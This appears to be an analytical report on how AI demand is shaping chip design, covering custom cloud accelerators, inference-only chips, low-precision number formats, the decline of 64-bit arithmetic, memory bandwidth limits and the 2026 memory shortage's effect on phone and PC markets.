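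Sales grew much faster than the forecast assumed. The whole industry took in $343 billion in 2016, and growth of 5% a year would have brought that to about $560 billion in 2026. NVIDIA alone now takes in $463 billion a year at the rate of its latest quarter. If factory costs kept growing at 13% a year, a new factory now costs about $21 billion, less than a fifth of NVIDIA's revenue for that quarter. Only part of this money reaches factories, because NVIDIA pays other companies to make its chips and keeps a large profit. But leading-edge manufacturing is no longer likely to stall for lack of revenue.

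The working paper predicted that specialised chips would use older, cheaper processes and so draw money away from the newest factories. AI chip designers have instead become major customers of those factories, which also make the best CPUs.

### Chips that cloud companies design for themselves

Within AI, the GPU now has the role that the CPU has in Thompson and Spanuth's model, because it handles many kinds of work and improves quickly. From the H100 of 2022 to Rubin, 16-bit arithmetic speed per chip grew about 41% a year, close to the CPU's rate in its best years, though the gain per dollar may be smaller. To be worth building, a more specialized AI chip therefore needs either a large speed-up over the GPU or a very large order.

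The biggest cloud companies can place such orders. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, plans to install 2 million more NVIDIA GPUs over two years. Suppose a company of that size spends $1 billion designing an AI chip that costs $5,000 to make. F/c would fall from 600,000 to 200,000, and because the thresholds in the table are proportional to F/c, each would fall by two thirds.

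Cloud companies also want to avoid paying NVIDIA's profit margin. The model assumes equal markups, but *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) describes the markups of Amazon's chip-selling competitors as huge. A company can therefore save money by building its own chips even if they are no faster than a GPU. Custom chips on their own are weak evidence that AI demand is changing what chips do, because some may just be a cheaper way to get much the same thing.

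Amazon's in-house chips, which include CPUs and networking chips, bring in more than $25 billion a year at the current rate, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026). Xie and colleagues report that Amazon will start selling its AI chip, Trainium3, to outside buyers next year, and that the chip does more work per dollar than NVIDIA's GB300 on the InferenceX benchmark. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts nearly 100 TPU customers, some of whom can now install TPUs in their own data centers. Each outside sale spreads the design cost and helps pay for the next chip, so the cycle that once improved CPUs now improves custom AI chips.

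### Chips for inference alone

Inference chips are better evidence of a change in direction, because they are proportioned differently from training chips. In January 2026 Ma and Patterson wrote that no one had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for language model inference. Inference versions had been training systems with fewer or smaller chips.

Google announced the TPU 8i three months later. In November it added the 8i Max, which puts two chips in one package to handle long inputs, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. The 8i can also train models, so Ma and Patterson's statement may still be literally true of TPUs.

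Amazon went further on December 1 with Trainium3SR, which runs prefill on the existing Trainium3 and decode on a new chip that keeps its data in SRAM. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Amazon's Ergo model produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the two chips together. AWS so far offers the system only in a limited preview.

That 5.5-fold gain is in speed, but the break-even formula is about work per dollar, and storing a large model in SRAM is expensive. Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters take up 550 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and a chip with as much SRAM as the TPU 8i could hold less than a thousandth of that. Decode chips of this kind make sense for customers who will pay extra for fast answers.

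A separate decode chip may also change what designers want from the main one. *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that Amazon is targeting 10 times the arithmetic speed and 5 times the memory bandwidth of Trainium3 for Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027. A year earlier the targets were 6 and 4 times. The arithmetic target has risen more than the bandwidth target, which is odd if memory is the bottleneck. Amazon may have decided that Trainium4 can leave the fastest decoding to other chips, though part of the tenfold gain could come from lower precision.

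AI could make narrow chips easier to justify by reducing design costs. 智东西 reports that AWS used AI agents to run hundreds of power-saving experiments, which cut months of circuit work to under a week and made one training circuit 30% more energy-efficient. In the model, halving the fixed cost halves the number of chips a company has to make to justify the design. But according to the working paper, the largest part of that cost is the masks, the stencils manufacturers use to print circuits, and faster design work does not make those cheaper.

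### When the algorithm changes

A specialized chip can lose its value if AI developers start using a different kind of model. Suppose a company expects to use a custom chip for four years, but a new algorithm makes it useless after two. The chip has done half the expected work for the same money, so it would have needed twice the speed-up to break even. If the company had bought GPUs, it could have moved them to another job.

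Language models outgrew the on-chip memory of Groq's and Cerebras's chips. Ma and Patterson consider the original designs, from about a decade ago, plausible for their time. Today's decode chips could instead have too little arithmetic if text models start to work like diffusion models, which are common in image generation. Diffusion models produce the whole output at once and then refine it over many steps. Ma and Patterson expect them to need more arithmetic, but not more memory or faster links, so a chip with a lot of SRAM and little arithmetic would suit them poorly.

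Designers also take smaller risks of this kind. AWS says Trainium3 has built-in hardware for mixture-of-experts routing, which would sit idle if developers stopped using mixture-of-experts models. Google's 8t and 8i can each run most work, so Google loses less if it misjudges demand. With Trainium3SR, Amazon also has to predict the ratio of decoding to prefill that customers will want, or one of its two chips will be underused.

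Model designs have been fairly stable lately. Xie and colleagues found no architectural innovations in Ergo that date from after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model. This is somewhat reassuring for chip designers, but Amazon developed Ergo together with Trainium3SR, so it had good reason to choose a design that suited the chip. Nearly two years of stability is also shorter than the time it takes to develop a chip and then use it for four years.

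## Low-precision arithmetic

A chip of a given size can do more arithmetic if it uses shorter numbers. NVIDIA's GPUs did AI arithmetic on 32-bit numbers in 2012 and can now use 4-bit numbers. Neural networks work well with numbers that short, but most scientific simulations do not, so chip area used for 4-bit arithmetic is of little use to scientists. Number formats are therefore a good place to check whether AI demand has changed the direction of chip design.

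### What the bits are for

Chips usually store numbers in floating point, the binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, some give the exponent, and the rest give the fraction:

value = ± 1.fraction × 2^exponent

For example, 6.5 is 1.625 × 2², and the 0.625 is stored as the fraction bits 101. More exponent bits extend a format's range to both smaller and larger numbers, and more fraction bits put its values closer together.

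| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 11 | 52 |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 |
| FP8, E4M3 version | 4 | 3 |
| FP8, E5M2 version | 5 | 2 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 |

Google introduced BF16 to get the range of a 32-bit number in 16 bits. According to *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024), the two 8-bit versions exist because weights and the values that pass forward through the network need precision during training, while gradients, which the software uses to adjust the weights, need range.

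To multiply two floating-point numbers, a chip adds the exponents and multiplies the fractions. Multiplying the fractions takes most of the circuitry. As in long multiplication, the chip multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the length. Counting the 1 in front of the fraction, an FP32 number has 24 bits to multiply and an FP16 number has 11. The 32-bit multiplier should therefore be about (24/11)², or 4.8, times as large. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) gives areas of 7,700 square micrometres for the 32-bit multiplier and 1,640 for the 16-bit one on an older manufacturing process, a ratio of 4.7. By the same rule, a 64-bit multiplier takes up about 23 times as much area as a 16-bit one.

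### Why neural networks tolerate coarse numbers

Small errors can build up in a simulation of the weather or a nuclear reactor, which may run for millions of steps, each starting from the result of the last. A neural network has far fewer steps in a row, so errors have less chance to build up. Each of its values is a sum of thousands of products, and the rounding errors go in both directions, so many cancel out. Training can also adjust the weights to make up for some of the remaining error. Chips reduce the error further by keeping the running total at higher precision. NVIDIA's first matrix units, for instance, multiplied 16-bit numbers but could add the results in 32 bits.

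Outliers are harder to deal with. Patel and Singh report that in language models above roughly 6.7 billion parameters, a few channels consistently carry values about 100 times larger than typical ones. Suppose a program scales and rounds a model's values to integers from −127 to 127, which fit in 8 bits. If it maps an outlier of 100 to 127, a typical value of 1 becomes 1.27, which rounds to 1. Most values then become −1, 0 or 1, and the model's accuracy drops sharply.

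Programmers found several ways around this. One method, LLM.int8(), keeps the outlier channels at 16 bits. Another, SmoothQuant, shrinks the outliers and enlarges the matching weights by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged.

### Block scaling

Block scaling deals with the problem in the number format. It divides values into small groups and gives each group its own scale, so a large value can reduce the precision of only the other values in its group.

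The 4-bit format in the table can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. To store a group of numbers, the chip divides them by a scale that turns the largest into 6 and rounds each result to the nearest of these values. It then multiplies by the scale to recover the numbers approximately. The next table shows this for eight numbers, once with a single scale of 0.4 and once with a scale of 0.01 for the first four and 0.4 for the others.

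| Original | Recovered, one scale | Recovered, two scales |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| −0.03 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 0.045 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| −2.4 | −2.4 | −2.4 |

With one scale, all four small numbers disappear. With two, they survive with a single small error.

Smaller groups are more accurate, but the chip has to store more scales. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, has an 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, which adds half a bit per number. Scaling takes little extra arithmetic, because the chip can add up all the products in a group before it applies the scales. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) describes a test chip on which this kind of scaling added 0.8% to the energy used.

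Choosing the scale well also helps. In a lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally gave the example of weights that run from −0.8 to 0.8 but mostly lie close to zero. Sixteen evenly spaced values across the whole range are about 0.107 apart. If the chip treats everything beyond ±0.2 as ±0.2, the spacing falls to 0.027, which gives most of the weights the precision of two extra bits but makes the few large weights less accurate. Dally said that 4 bits are almost as good as 6 at the best cut-off.

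### How much of the speed came from precision

NVIDIA added shorter number formats in nearly every GPU generation. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) dates hardware for 16-bit arithmetic to 2016 and the matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, to 2017. Support for 8-bit integers followed in the next generation, 8-bit floating point in 2022, and 6-bit and 4-bit floating point in 2024. Google's latest TPUs also do 4-bit arithmetic.

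By Dally's count, the peak AI inference speed of a single NVIDIA GPU rose about 5,000-fold in the 12 years to 2024. Dally attributes the increase to five sources, whose gains multiply to 4,800. The last column gives each gain in doublings.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 | 5.0 |
| Instructions that do more work each | 12.5 | 3.6 |
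| Smaller transistors | 3 | 1.6 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 1.0 |
| Two pieces of silicon per GPU instead of one | 2 | 1.0 |

Shorter numbers account for five of the twelve doublings, and smaller transistors for fewer than two. Fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 30 picojoules, while a 16-bit multiply-and-add takes 1.5, so a matrix instruction saves energy by spreading that overhead across 128 operations. An earlier version of the breakdown, from 2023, showed a 1,000-fold gain over ten years, with a factor of 16 from number formats and 2.5 from transistors.

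These are NVIDIA's own figures, and they describe peak speeds. The factor of two for skipping zeros, for example, applies only if developers have set half of the weights to zero in a fixed pattern. A 4-bit calculation is also less useful than a 32-bit one to anyone who needs the extra digits. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that comparing speeds at different precisions inflates the rate of progress. They find that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, whereas by Dally's numbers speed doubled about once a year. But for an AI company whose models work just as well at 4 bits, the faster rate is more accurate.

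The breakdown suggests a large change in direction, because smaller transistors benefit everyone who uses a GPU, while the factor of 32 benefits only users who can work with low-precision numbers.

### The decline of 64-bit arithmetic

Arithmetic on 64-bit numbers is the clearest test of whether that change left other users worse off. Scientists need it but AI has almost no use for it, and its large multipliers take up chip space that could hold low-precision units. The table gives peak speeds in trillions of calculations a second, excluding the speedup from skipping zeros. The V100, A100 and H100 figures for 64 and 16 bits come from Dongarra and colleagues, the A100's 4-bit figure from slides for an ACM talk, and the rest from NVIDIA's specifications.

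| GPU | 64-bit | 16-bit | Shortest format | 16-bit speed ÷ 64-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 7.8 | 125 | 125 (16-bit) | 16 |
| A100 (2020) | 19.5 | 312 | 1,248 (4-bit integer) | 16 |
| H100 (2022) | 67 | 989 | 2,000 (8-bit) | 15 |
| B200 (2024) | 37 | 2,250 | 9,000 (4-bit) | 61 |
| B300 (2025) | 1.25 | 2,250 | 13,500 (4-bit) | 1,800 |
| Rubin (2026) | 33 | 4,000 | 35,000 (4-bit) | 121 |

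Until 2022, AI demand for low-precision arithmetic did not reduce the 64-bit speed available to scientists. Between the V100 and the H100, 64-bit speed grew slightly faster than 16-bit speed, partly because NVIDIA added 64-bit matrix units. But the later B200 has only about half the 64-bit speed of the H100, even though it contains two large pieces of silicon instead of one.

The B200 and B300 make the best comparison because they belong to the same generation and have the same 16-bit speed. The B300 is 50% faster than the B200 at 4-bit arithmetic but 97% slower at 64-bit. *Compute System Organization for High Frequency High Order Wavefront Sensing and Control* (2026) describes this as a deliberate reallocation of silicon. AMD made a similar cut between its MI355X, which does 78.6 trillion 64-bit calculations a second, and its newer MI455X, which does 5 trillion.

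However, Rubin restores most of the 64-bit speed. NVIDIA (2026) advertises this to scientific customers, and Rubin's buyers include the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre and Los Alamos National Laboratory. Scientists evidently still have some influence on the design. Even so, Rubin does half as much 64-bit arithmetic as the H100 and four times as much 16-bit arithmetic.

The wavefront paper, on the fine control of light in optical instruments, warns that commercial hardware is likely to become less suitable for this work. The calculations need both fast memory and high precision, and the chips with the fastest memory are designed for AI. *A Precision Emulation Approach to the GPU Acceleration* (2026), on calculations of how electrons behave in materials, blames "AI mania" for the loss of 64-bit hardware. It says that university computing centres now have to balance AI chips against conventional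 ones.

### Rebuilding 64-bit results from short numbers

As a remedy, the same paper suggests emulating 64-bit arithmetic on low-precision units. The usual method, the Ozaki scheme, was proposed in 2012. It splits each matrix into slices that hold a few bits of every number, multiplies the slices on the fast units, and adds up the results with the right scaling. In the same way, someone who can multiply only two-digit numbers can work out 1,234 × 5,678 by multiplying 12 and 34 each by 56 and 78, then adding the scaled results.

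Full accuracy with 8-bit integers requires splitting each matrix into seven or eight slices and doing up to 64 matrix multiplications, though software can skip some. A newer version needs only 15 or 16 multiplications because it uses remainders. For example, 4 × 6 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7, and the only number below 35 with both remainders is 24. The software chooses divisors small enough for 8-bit arithmetic, does one matrix multiplication for each, and reconstructs the full result from the remainders.

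Emulation works well for large matrix multiplications. In preliminary tests on a B200, Dongarra and colleagues, some of whom work at NVIDIA, solved a large system of equations twice as fast with emulation as with the chip's own 64-bit units. NVIDIA has since added emulation to cuBLAS, its standard library for matrix arithmetic. The company rates Rubin at 200 trillion emulated 64-bit calculations a second, three times the speed of the H100's 64-bit units.

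But most scientific computing is not large matrix multiplication. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) profiled 47 configurations of 11 scientific applications and benchmarks, and estimated that emulation suits less than 10% of the field. Emulation also takes up to about 120 gigabytes of memory to multiply two 40,960 by 40,960 matrices, compared with 37.5 gigabytes normally. On the B200 and MI355X, emulation was faster only for matrices with at least about 4,096 rows and columns.

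Emulation can also reduce accuracy. Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied the columns of one matrix by various powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same powers, which should leave the product unchanged. The 64-bit hardware gave the same answer, but the emulated answers lost accuracy even with modest powers and became badly wrong with larger ones.

The paper comes from AMD, which competes with NVIDIA for supercomputers, but it also reports the effects of AMD's own cuts. It estimates that 64-bit speed would limit about 50 of the 131 pieces of code measured on NVIDIA's Rubin, and roughly 100 on AMD's MI455X. On today's AMD chips, memory bandwidth limits most of them. These estimates undercut a common defence of the cuts, that scientific programs spend most of their time waiting for memory anyway, because that stops being true once designers remove enough 64-bit arithmetic.

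*FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) starts from the same problem but draws the opposite conclusion, that low-precision units should be used far more widely in place of 64-bit hardware. Its example is a stencil, a calculation that updates each point on a grid from its neighbours. With memory that supplies 8 trillion bytes a second, the stencil could run at 4 trillion calculations a second, but a chip with the B300's 64-bit speed holds it to 1.3 trillion while the low-precision units sit idle. Świrydowicz and colleagues reply that stencils and most other scientific code cannot be written as large matrix multiplications. Unless someone finds an efficient way to do that, emulation will make up for only a small part of what scientists have lost.

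Emulation slightly weakens the 64-bit test, since NVIDIA may have cut the hardware partly because it expected software to replace it. But emulation is fast only because AI buyers paid for so much low-precision arithmetic, and its developers have to follow whatever formats AI uses. The first versions for GPUs used 16-bit floating point, and later ones used 8-bit integers. A B200 performs 4,500 trillion 8-bit integer calculations a second, but Rubin performs only 250 trillion, compared with 17,500 trillion in 8-bit floating point. In *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, Mukunoki (2025) reworked the method for 8-bit floating point because chip designers were moving away from integers.

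### How much further precision can fall

Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would bring the format to a single bit. The latest halving also gained less than the earlier ones. In Dally's breakdowns, moving from 32 bits to 8 brought a 16-fold gain, while moving from 8 to 4 brought only a twofold gain. On Rubin, 4-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 8-bit. This is probably partly because the circuitry for adding exponents, applying scales and keeping totals doesn't shrink with the fraction. If two more halvings each doubled the speed, arithmetic would be four times as fast as it is at 4 bits.

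Accuracy may set a limit before then. In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Precision*, by Kumar and colleagues, fitted a formula to hundreds of small training runs. A model trained with fewer bits behaved like one with fewer parameters. Below some precision, this loss outweighed the gain from using the saved compute to train a larger model. The best precision for training was around 7 or 8 bits. This matched practice at the time, when DeepSeek was training its V3 model largely in 8 bits under limits on the chips it could buy.

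Later results were better than this suggested. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, and its accuracy closely matched that of an 8-bit version. They kept some sensitive layers at higher precision and rounded gradients up or down at random so the errors would average out. NVIDIA then used NVFP4 to train the larger models in its Nemotron 3 family, and its 2026 specifications for Rubin list a separate speed for 4-bit training. The earlier paper's runs did not use NVFP4, so the optimum it found may have reflected the formats of the time as much as any lasting limit.

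Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that gains from shorter numbers can continue. Dally, who has a commercial interest, is more optimistic. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, Dally said the next step would be harder than the earlier ones but formats could go well below 4 bits. One option is to store the logarithm of each number, which turns multiplication into addition. In Dally's 4-bit example, the worst rounding error is 9% with logarithms and 13% with floating point. Adding numbers stored this way is awkward because they have to be converted back, but a chip can delay most of that conversion until the end of a long sum.

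Dally also pointed out that compression can store some values in less than one bit on average, by giving the most common ones the shortest codes. A chip would have to unpack these values before multiplying them, so compression would save memory and bandwidth but not arithmetic.

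## Memory

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers makes arithmetic 4.4 times as fast on NVIDIA's Rubin but only halves the bytes the chip has to read. Low precision has therefore made memory a tighter limit, especially in decode.

### Idle arithmetic during decode

Decoding is slow because the chip has to read every active weight again for each new token. Batching lets many users share each read of the weights, but the chip also has to read each user's key-value cache.

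Suppose one Rubin GPU runs Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights and caches, and each user's conversation is 8,192 tokens long. NVIDIA lists the chip at 17,500 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, with 288 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes a second. The weights take up 70 gigabytes and each cache takes up 1.34. Each new token needs about 161 billion calculations: 140 billion with the weights, and 21 billion to look back through the cache. With B users, a step that gives everyone one token takes the longer of these two times, in seconds:

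memory time = (70 + 1.34 × B) / 19,200

arithmetic time = (161 × B) / 17,500,000

| Users | Time per step (ms) | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users | Arithmetic left idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 269 | 269 | 99.8% |
| 8 | 4.2 | 238 | 1,900 | 98.2% |
| 32 | 5.9 | 170 | 5,400 | 95.0% |
| 128 | 12.6 | 79 | 10,200 | 90.6% |
| 162 | 15.0 | 67 | 10,800 | 90.0% |

At 162 users the memory is full, but nine tenths of the chip's arithmetic capacity is still idle. A larger memory would hardly help, because the idle share would stay above 86% with any number of users. Each byte of cache supports only 16 calculations, while the chip needs 911 per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. With short conversations of 1,024 tokens each, the chip could hold about 1,300 users and would leave only about 29% of its arithmetic capacity idle.

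The last 34 users in the table add just 6% to total output. The caches cause this plateau. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) points out that people often take a plateau like this as a sign that arithmetic has become the limit.

Measurements on real chips also indicate that decode is memory-bound. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) tested small batches on the H100 and extrapolated that the main weight multiplications would strain arithmetic and memory equally at between 25 and 49 users. Operators rarely run batches as large as 25, because each user would wait too long for an answer.

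Davies, Crago and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) reached a similar conclusion with their own model in *Efficient LLM Inference*. They calculate that with 32 users, Llama 3 405B does about 42 calculations per byte and DeepSeek V3 about 90. They did find exceptions, as DeepSeek V3 could reach the arithmetic limit with large batches and short conversations. But decode takes up most of the hardware in practice. DeepSeek uses ten times as many servers for decode as for prefill.

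Mixture-of-experts models also get less out of batching, because different users' tokens go to different experts. If each token has probability q of needing a given expert, the chance that a batch of b tokens needs it is

1 − (1 − q)^b

DeepSeek V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts. If the choices are random, each expert has a 1/32 chance of being used for a given token. A batch of 32 tokens then needs about 163 experts, and the chip uses each expert it reads for only 1.6 tokens on average.

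### The memory wall

Engineers call the growing gap between the speed of arithmetic and the speed of memory the memory wall. Ma and Patterson's figures, an 80-fold rise in arithmetic speed against a 17-fold rise in memory bandwidth, are for 64-bit arithmetic, which AI rarely uses. A more useful measure is the number of users a chip must serve at once before arithmetic becomes the limit, ignoring caches. The H100 needs about 300 at either 16 or 8 bits, while Rubin needs 208 at 16 bits and about 460 at 8 or 4. Since 2022, the gap has therefore grown by about half for companies that have moved to shorter numbers, but shrunk for those still using 16-bit numbers.

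Memory capacity has also fallen behind arithmetic speed. *FengHuang*, a Microsoft Research report, finds that GPU arithmetic per gigabyte of memory rose 34-fold from the V100 to the GB200. The rise is only about threefold in 16-bit arithmetic, so the larger figure must depend heavily on shorter number formats. But the calculations a model needs per token, relative to the memory it takes up, fell about tenfold from GPT-2 to DeepSeek V3.

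Part of the cause is physical, because the dies in an HBM stack are DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, which is getting denser more slowly. Ma and Patterson report that the capacity of a die used to quadruple every three to six years, but the latest quadrupling, from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014, will take more than ten. HBM makers have kept improving their stacks by adding more dies and connections. A stack has gone from 4 dies supplying 128 gigabytes a second in 2013 to up to 16 dies supplying about 2,000 now.

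HBM has become more expensive because taller stacks are harder to make. Ma and Patterson report that its cost per gigabyte and its cost per unit of bandwidth both rose 1.35-fold from 2023 to 2025. Over roughly the same period, the cost per gigabyte of ordinary DDR4 memory fell to 0.54 of its 2022 level, so the ratio of HBM's cost to DDR4's rose about 2.5-fold. The HBM prices come from a 2024 Citi report, so the 2025 figures are presumably forecasts.

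### What AI companies spend on memory

The research group Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of AI chip component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025 (Somala 2026, *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*). Spending on HBM grew from about $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025. Epoch used company filings and analyst reports to work out the component costs of each AI chip from NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon, then multiplied them by the number of chips produced.

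Memory's share of total cost has probably risen, though by how much is uncertain. Allowing for error only in the cost of memory, Epoch AI puts the share at 48–56% in early 2024 and 60–67% in late 2025. If all the other costs are also wrong, in the opposite direction from memory's, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73%, and they overlap. But the same method produced both estimates, so an error would probably shift both in the same direction.

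Higher prices only partly explain memory's rising share of spending, because chips also carry more memory. NVIDIA's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, up from 141 in the earlier H200. When an input becomes more expensive and buyers cannot easily replace it, its share of spending rises, so the trend is consistent with memory and arithmetic being complements. It is also consistent with greater demand for long conversations.

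If a 1% improvement is worth about 1% of spending, a 1% improvement in HBM was worth about $320 million in 2025. The same improvement in processor silicon, which made up about 13% of component costs, was worth about $70 million. The real difference is smaller, because component costs exclude design work and profit margins, which buyers pay for mainly in the processor.

*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates the combined memory bandwidth of all the AI chips that five large designers had shipped since 2022. The total reached about 70 million terabytes per second by the end of 2025 and was growing 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI multiplied shipments by the bandwidth on each chip's data sheet. NVIDIA does not report H100 and H200 sales separately, so Epoch AI estimated the mix from press reports and company statements. Given uncertainty about which versions of each chip sold, the total could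 range from 68 to 75 million terabytes per second and annual growth from 4.0- to 4.5-fold.

Most of this growth came from selling more chips. Bandwidth per chip grew about 55% a year from the H100 to Rubin, which accounts for well under half of a fourfold annual increase. Total bandwidth is a useful rough measure of how much AI the world can run, but it is weak evidence of the direction of research.

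### New memory designs

HBM4, the version in Rubin, doubles the number of data pins on each stack to 2,048. The bottom layer of the stack, the base die, passes data between the processor and the memory above the die. Designers can customise this layer, for example by adding arithmetic units that process data before it leaves the stack. Ma and Patterson estimate that this would cut power use by a factor of two to three, because the data travels a shorter distance. It would not increase bandwidth, because the connections to the memory above stay the same.

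NVIDIA changed its plans for Rubin's memory more than its plans for arithmetic. Lockwood's notes on the chip record an early plan for 13 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gives 22 at the launch in January 2026, and NVIDIA now lists 19.2. The rack's 4-bit inference speed stayed at 3,600 petaFLOPS throughout. NVIDIA may have raised the bandwidth to meet demand for faster decoding, or its suppliers may have done better than it first assumed.

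The length of a processor's edge limits how many links it can have to the HBM beside it, because every link must cross that edge and manufacturers cannot print a single die larger than 26 by 33 millimetres. Future generations will have to send data faster over each link or put the memory somewhere else.

High-bandwidth flash would increase capacity instead, by stacking flash, the storage in phones and solid-state drives, in the same way as HBM. In Ma and Patterson's comparison, a flash stack holds 512 gigabytes, while an HBM4 stack with the same read speed holds 48. However, flash takes microseconds to begin a read, while DRAM takes tens of nanoseconds, and flash wears out after too many writes. It suits weights, which don't change during inference, but not key-value caches, which change with every token. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (2026) concludes that the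 technology still needs much better write speed and endurance.

An, Li and Du (2026), in *When Is High-Bandwidth Flash Cost-Effective for LLM Inference?*, simulated when flash would save money. They assumed that power limits would hold each stack to 281 gigabytes a second, about a sixth of the speed in Ma and Patterson's comparison. In one case, four users chat with Muse Spark Open, a model from Meta with 816 billion parameters. A conventional system needs 16 H200-class GPUs, mostly just to hold the weights. With flash, two GPUs and eight stacks are enough, so flash is cheaper as long as a stack costs less than

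(16 − 2) / 8 = 1.75 GPUs

Flash reduced the number of GPUs in 98 of 468 comparisons, and 63 of those systems were still cheaper when a stack cost half as much as a GPU. It never reduced the number for sessions in which the model uses tools, as coding agents do. When An and colleagues varied their assumptions in nine ways, only 2 of the 14 savings they checked remained under every change.

Another approach moves the arithmetic closer to the data. Its most extreme form, processing in memory, puts many small processors on each memory die. Ma and Patterson estimate that this gives 5 to 10 times the bandwidth per watt of standard memory, but software has to divide the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to communicate. The processors also take up space that could hold data, and they run slowly because the manufacturing process is designed for memory. For data centers, Ma and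 Patterson therefore prefer processing near memory, which puts the processors on a separate die next to the memory. This gives only 2 to 5 times the bandwidth per watt of standard memory, but the pieces can be about 1,000 times larger.

3D stacking places memory directly above or below the processor, so the connections between them can use the whole surface instead of the edge. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) describes a method that fits 110,000 copper connections into a square millimetre and uses 77% to 83% less energy per bit than HBM.

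The main problem is heat. If the memory is on top, the processor's heat has to escape through it, and if the processor is on top, its power has to come up through the memory. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor more slowly, since decoding leaves most of its arithmetic capacity idle. This would trade arithmetic for bandwidth, which would be a clear change of direction in chip design.

Long, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Upright DRAM on Logic*, propose standing the memory dies on edge on top of the processor, with coolant flowing between them. With today's connections, their simulated design reaches only 2.6 terabytes a second, compared with 8.9 for HBM beside the same processor. With the finer connections they expect in future, it reaches 45.2, compared with 14.9 for HBM. Power and data have to share the bottom edge of each die, and the voltage drop across the die then becomes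 the limit. Tripling the bandwidth would multiply decode output by only 2.1 to 2.4, partly because the host computer's work takes up some of each step.

Some companies are building stacked alternatives to HBM. In June 2026, Intel, SoftBank's subsidiary SAIMEMORY and two Taiwanese companies helped demonstrate nine-layer 3D DRAM, according to *Taiwan joins post-HBM memory race with Intel, SoftBank* (Wang, 2026).

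Software can save memory without new hardware. *XQUANT* (Tomar, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) stores the input to each layer of a model and recalculates the keys and values from it when the model needs them. This halves the memory needed, and storing the inputs in fewer bits brings the saving to about 7.7-fold with little loss of accuracy. The method needs an extra compression step for models whose heads already share keys and values, and the added arithmetic may slow models down on today's chips. Hicks would have predicted this kind of invention, since it uses more arithmetic, which is plentiful, to save memory, which is scarce.

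### The 2026 shortage

Packaging was the tightest limit on AI chip production until TSMC, which makes and packages most of these chips, expanded its packaging capacity during 2025. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) then became the tightest limit, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). In 2025, after export controls had cut off Chinese buyers, the four big American chip designers bought about 90% of the world's HBM but only about 12% of its advanced processor silicon. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

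The shortage then spread to ordinary memory. HBM and phone memory compete for the same DRAM production capacity, and manufacturers prioritize data centers because margins there are higher, as The Star's *Smartphone market set for biggest-ever decline in 2026 on memory price surge* (2026) reports. By August, memory costs had risen more than 300% in a year, according to the market research firm IDC (2026). AI orders and supply agreements now take up about half of all DRAM and flash capacity.

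People who buy cheap devices bear much of the cost. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, reports IDC's December forecast:

| | 2025 | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphones sold | 1.27 billion | 953 million |
| Smartphones under $200 | 533 million | 180 million |
| Average smartphone price | about $455 | $682 |

IDC expects Android phones to account for about 90% of the fall in phone sales between 2026 and 2027, while Apple's sales fall only 2.8%. It also forecasts that PC sales will drop to 227 million in 2027, the lowest since 2005.

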